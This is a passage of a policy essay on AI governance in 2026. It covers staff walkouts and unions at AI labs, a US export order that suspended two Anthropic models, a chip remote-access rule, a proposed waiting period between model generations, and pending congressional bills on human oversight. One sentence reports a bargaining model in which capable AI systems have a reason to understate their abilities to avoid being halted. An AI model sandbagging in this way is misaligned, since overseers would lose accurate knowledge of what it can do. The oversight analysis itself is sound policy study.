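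Davidson and colleagues therefore want people to check both the systems and those who control them. They recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. Governments should buy AI for critical work from more than one independent provider. Relatively few auditors could do much of this, so it could continue after most other labour had disappeared, but the auditors would need access that the project's leaders could not withdraw.

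### Covering for the people who leave

Some staff at Google DeepMind are trying to turn their leverage into a lasting right to refuse work. On 12 November 2026, two unions applied to Britain's Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot that would cover about 1,000 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number at 1,200. The organisers want a collective agreement that lets people refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. They say DeepMind's position is that a union could bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. They told Steinhorn that they want to organise before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

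They may have less time than they would if agents had to replace everyone. Suppose a fraction q of a company's staff walks out, and agents make everyone who stays m times as productive as before. The company can keep up its old output as long as

q ≤ 1 − 1/m

If AI agents double each person's output, half the staff can leave without reducing the total, and if they quadruple it, three-quarters can. At OpenAI in 2023, the 23 people who had not signed the letter would each have had to do the work of 33. No AI system of the time could have made that possible. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI speeds up their work twelvefold. If that were accurate, it would make up for the loss of eleven in every twelve employees.

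The formula makes the company look safer than it is, because it treats all employees as interchangeable. The people who leave may include the only ones who understand a critical system, and agents still rely on staff for most of the judgement in research. The formula also compares the company with its own past, not with its competitors. A competitor with the same agents and a full staff would work twice as fast as a company that had lost half its people. Competition therefore preserves some of the staff's leverage over a single employer, even though it makes that employer reluctant to slow down. If people walked out of every leading company at once, none would fall behind the others, so each would have less reason to give in. But staff seeking restraint would still get the slowdown in AI development they wanted, until agents could replace the lost work.

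Whether refusal still works thus depends on what the staff are trying to do. To change a company's policy, they have to cause more disruption than it can easily bear, and a minority may no longer be able to do so once agents can cover for them while the company hires replacements. Staff who want to stop a particular model have to make sure that nobody finishes it. A unanimous walkout could probably still do this today, because people guide most of the agents' work and deal with failures the agents can't handle. Once agents can complete a training run by themselves, it would not stop a run that managers wanted to continue.

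Nobody can be sure how close a company is to either point until its staff leave. As with the paired bacteria, the shock itself might end the dependence, because a walkout would give managers a reason to let agents into systems that only staff had been allowed to touch. If the agents did the work well enough, managers might never revoke that access, and the staff would return to a weaker position than before.

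Employees can also act as witnesses, even if they are easy to replace. Sofia Liguori, a researcher, resigned from DeepMind because she thought its military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She also published her employment agreement, which barred staff from ever disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now considering amending those agreements. One person brought this about, but only because she had worked there. If agents did nearly all the research, very few people would know what a company was training its models to do, and its chief executive might have chosen all of them.

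## Government power over models and chips: the US orders and bills of 2026

Researchers can delay an AI model only while their company needs their work, whereas a government has leverage without supplying anything. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and late that day the company switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

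### The June letter to Anthropic

The department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the models, Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The ban covered all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic also cut off Americans to make sure it complied.

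If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer there, American export law treats this as an export to France, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports on national security grounds, and the department can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. It imposed the June measure this way. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the department withdrew the measure, it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the two models, including deemed exports.

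The executive order on AI that President Trump had signed earlier that month would not have supported such a step. It set up a "voluntary framework" for the government to review frontier models. Just Security points out that the order disclaims any compulsory licensing and cites no statute that would allow it, so the courts would soon have stopped an attempt to impose it. Export law gave the administration the power that the order lacked. In the Foundation for American Innovation post *What Should Be Done* (2026), a critic who had predicted that the voluntary scheme would work as compulsory pre-approval treats the events of June as confirmation.

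OpenAI received no such order. On 26 June, after pressure from the administration, the company confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier had presumably made the request harder to refuse.

The same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, though its letter did not mention Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. In a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

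The episode kept customers from using two models for nearly three weeks. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the government told Anthropic to delete the weights, stop training or keep its American staff from using the models for research. Read literally, the ban did cover foreign researchers at Anthropic, which could have slowed the company down. But it did not apply to American employees using Fable 5 on American machines, so it interrupted the copying of models for customers without stopping the models from helping to build their successors.

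The order also cut off more users than it had to, because Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the episode, advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. A company that had them could keep serving Americans under an identical order, which might then cut off fewer users. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, no order could have recalled them.

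Within two weeks, the government had made its first exception, deciding that some defenders should regain access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. That may have been sensible, but it suggests that officials will find a model harder to withdraw once hospitals and utilities rely on it every day. Hendrycks gave a similar warning in 2023, that AI agents could become so entwined with essential functions, such as power grids, that people would find it hard to deactivate them.

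### Why governments prefer to control chips

A government that wants to limit who can train AI could try to control the data, the methods or the hardware. Data and methods are information, which people can copy and send abroad in seconds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why hardware is easier to control. Large collections of AI chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep them from a particular customer, and each chip can serve only one user at a time. They are also quantifiable, since officials can count them and look up their speed, and very few companies can make them.

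Governments could use control over computing to see who is training large models, steer computing towards projects they favour, and enforce rules. One idea from Sastry and colleagues is hardware that would run a risky training job only if several parties agreed. This hardware would be purely a control point, since the parties approving the job would contribute no labour to the model. Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over computing could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they suggest exempting small-scale computing.

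Current American policy uses only part of this argument, to keep advanced chips from particular countries. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. But a Chinese company could still rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre and send its training job there over the internet.

A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies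 if the customer's ultimate parent is based there.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores

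989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. That is small by the standards of the leading companies, but still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same peak speed. With 760 such chips, it would take about five months, not counting the experiments beforehand.

According to Morrison Foerster, the total covers linked data centres that work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between two buildings. The rule also applies if an operator begins serving Chinese customers after importing chips for someone else. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,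 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The effect on a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, depends on how much it relies on overseas data centres. Suppose losing access to them would double the time between its major releases, from six months to a year. US officials could then halve the Kimi lineage's rate of reproduction, but not stop it, without employing any of the company's researchers or knowing anything about the models' design.

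### Three ways around a chip limit

Better training methods weaken any fixed limit. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 6,800 H100s today would take about 760 in two years, which is within the new limit. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would soon be regulating machines that universities and ordinary businesses use. The leading companies would benefit from the same methods, so the controls might still keep Chinese developers behind. Delaying a rival is therefore a realistic aim for chip controls, but permanently keeping a dangerous ability from everyone is unrealistic if methods keep improving.

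Smuggling is a more immediate problem. Chips may be easy to count in principle, but someone has to count them after they are sold. Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested it could help the department answer its critics. The Information has separately reported on more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Assuming each chip and its share of a server costs $40,000, that would buy 175,000 chips, more than 200 times the rule's limit for a data centre. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware that chips were being diverted to China through it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

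The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. This would be partner switching, which in plants tended to last once the new partner worked well enough. Chinese chips that fall short of Nvidia's best could still sell to customers with no alternative, and those sales would help pay for the next version. Stricter enforcement of the rule therefore gives the United States more leverage now, but possibly less in ten years. This is an argument for using the time gained, though some critics take it as an argument against the controls.

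The rule doesn't restrict what American companies do with their own chips. It also formally abolished the export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The United States therefore has a detailed standing rule for chips but none for weights, although the June letter shows that officials can act against a particular model without one.

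### Which steps the new proposals would reserve for people

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would regulate work inside AI laboratories. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for such a law. It argues for slowing AI development enough to proceed safely, but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

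*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the proposals. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they began training a model or using it internally, as well as before release. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work in the laboratories, as supervisors do in large banks, with much the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. They could not go ahead with a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had kept up.

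The wait is the newest part. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

A wait of fixed length matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory takes 180 days to build each model and needs the latest model's help to start on the next. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 8 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 50 per cent longer. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the 14-day wait makes the cycle 47 per cent longer, and the 90-day wait makes it four times as long. However fast the agents become, a 90-day wait limits the laboratory to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait limits it to about 26.

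These figures overstate the delay, because the previous model could continue the research in the meantime. A company might also release a series of models that each improve too little to count as significantly more capable, or it might understate what a model can do. In Mohseni's bargaining model, capable systems themselves have a reason to understate their abilities if people respond to high scores by halting them.

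The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI might need only six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add less than three months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half, which is enough time to pass a law or finish a serious investigation. But a waiting period doesn't oblige anyone to use the time. The human step in Amodei's plan is the work of the testers and evaluators, who could use the wait to find a reason to block the model.

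Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which is law yet. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act, which included independent audits, reports of serious incidents and uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte's name is not on the new version so far. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, but it is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

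All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim and colleagues explain. They differ in which step needs a person's decision:

| Proposal | Step it would reserve for people | What could still happen without their approval |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Testers may block training or release; evaluators work inside the company | A stronger model starts work on its successor once the wait is over, if nobody has blocked it |
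| FRONTIER Act | Officials may block a model they judge dangerous | Release of any model they don't block; there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Officials must approve each advanced model before release | Use inside the company before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models before internal or external use; officials may require human oversight of development | Most things for the first 18 months, apart from what an emergency order halts |

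The MONITOR Act has the strictest release rule, but as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the licence applies late. It would still let companies use unlicensed models in their own research, much as the June order against Anthropic did.

The draft SAFE AI Act also covers internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast capabilities grow and make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. They see the bill's main weakness as the 18-month delay before most of the measures apply. A laboratory that produced a new generation every six months would complete three in that time. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

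Much depends on how "meaningful" is defined. If agents submit 500 changes a day, one employee who has to approve them all has less than a minute for each. The company could then show a human signature on every change even though the employee exercised almost no judgement. To prevent this, a regulator would have to specify what reviewers must understand and how much time they get, and sometimes plant a bad change to see whether they catch it.

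### Whether competition would get round them

Hendrycks's more fundamental objection to such rules is that making AI's spread depend on people would be an artificial imposition, which competition may get round. A plant keeps its root fungi because it would run short of phosphorus without them, but a laboratory that skipped a compulsory human review would finish sooner and lose nothing that the model needs.

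If a model takes 180 days to build, a company that waits 90 days each time produces four models in three years, while a rival that doesn't wait produces six. Companies that obey would have a reason to lobby for shorter waits, move work abroad or read the rules as loosely as possible. Hendrycks expects some businesses to replace an instruction not to break the law with one not to get caught, or to risk being caught when the fine is smaller than the profit. A fine smaller than the value of a three-month lead would not deter such businesses.

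Artificial requirements can nonetheless last a long time. Drug companies could earn money sooner if they skipped clinical trials, but since 1962 American law has required evidence that new drugs work. Companies around the world still run trials to meet that requirement because the regulator controls access to a market they need. This is a good argument about selling AI, but it's weaker for internal research, since a company that uses a secret model to build its successor doesn't need a buyer.

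Chips could make evasion harder there, because a company can hide what an agent is working on more easily than it can hide 100,000 processors. A regulator with access to computing records could therefore check whether a new model had begun work too early. Only a handful of companies operate on that scale, and none can easily obtain a second set of machines in secret. Supporters of a human step can therefore use Sastry and colleagues' argument, provided governments apply it at home as well as to China.

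Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A single 90-day wait fits within that lead, but four would use up almost all of a twelve-month lead if Chinese companies didn't slow down too. Amodei wants tighter export controls for this reason. If losing access to overseas chips doubled the time between Chinese companies' releases, American companies could wait a long time in every generation without losing their lead. Smuggling would then undermine both the chip rule and the waiting period.

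Amodei's other answer is to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but that is far less than an agreement to wait. The US would also be negotiating while trying to deny China chips, so China might ask for some chips in return. The outcome is hard to predict.

Hendrycks is right that a legally required human step would need continual enforcement. In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, good behaviour produced by restrictions fades once the restrictions end, unless people reward it in some other way. But imperfect enforcement can still be useful, as long as it catches enough of the few companies able to build frontier models during the years when an uncontrolled model would be most dangerous.

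### Whether the companies are writing their own rules

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when regulation ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain, often because established companies can afford requirements that would ruin a newcomer.

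Amodei's waiting period would be an odd example of this. It would apply whenever a company produced a much stronger model, so it would delay the leader while those behind caught up with older methods. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The charge is more plausible for testing and licensing. A new company that had just reached the frontier would have to pay for audits, assessments and secure facilities before it had the revenue of the companies it was challenging.

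Supporters of regulation have made the opposite complaint about capture, that a company is trying to weaken the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. On this view, Anthropic was seeking a mild law to forestall a strict one. The November plan partly answers the complaint, because it would let testers block internal training and would let states set stricter rules than federal law. But the plan is only an outline, and the October draft showed that a company's principles can change a lot by the time they are written into a bill.

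Evaluators who work inside companies could also be captured, whoever writes the law. Amodei takes bank supervision as his model, and its record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and his report found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks they worked in. AI evaluators would work with likeable experts who know more than they do and could later offer them jobs at several times their salary. Rotating evaluators between companies and restricting the jobs they can take afterwards would help, but both would make it harder to recruit people who understand the technology.

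### Whether officials can judge what they approve

Officials already had trouble deciding which models to approve in June, when people still did much of the research. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. PYMNTS reported that he called the result an "almost vibes-based system". Khan had served the other party and was not a neutral observer, but the public record gives little reason to disagree with him. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the government's reversal to safeguards that Anthropic had added. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

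The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Secrecy may keep some security details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials have a standard and apply it equally to every company.

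The authorship of the chip rule raises a similar doubt. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury may have written a good rule, but the export control specialists who will have to enforce it work at BIS.

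Automated research would make the officials' task harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress from people writing code on laptops to agents that hand hours of work to other agents. It concludes that monitoring will matter much more if AI systems can build their own successors. But regulators now learn about a model partly by questioning the people who made it, and those people might not know the answers if agents had chosen the experiments and written the code. Officials could read the agents' records themselves, which might run to millions of pages, or have another AI system read them. Using an AI system would make them dependent on its supplier, which could be the company under review or one of its competitors.

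Some controls take much less expertise to enforce than others. An official who doesn't understand how a model works can still check whether 90 days have passed, whether a data centre has more chips than its licence allows, or whether evaluators got the access they were promised. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to build its successor takes far more expertise. Even the 90-day waiting period depends on someone judging that the new model is significantly more capable than the last.

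If officials can't decide whether a model should be released, the MONITOR Act would keep it unreleased because the company needs approval, while the FRONTIER Act would let it through because the government has to step in to block a release. Officials who can't explain a refusal may find it hard to maintain for long against a company with millions of impatient customers, so requiring approval may be less safe than it looks.

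Governments could train more people to judge the laboratories' work. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would learn a lot by being in the laboratories while people there still understand most of that work. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, which should also create jobs for people with these skills. But the developers will choose and presumably pay those auditors. The best candidates are also the researchers AI companies most want to employ, and no government would match the companies' salaries, at least while the companies still need these researchers.
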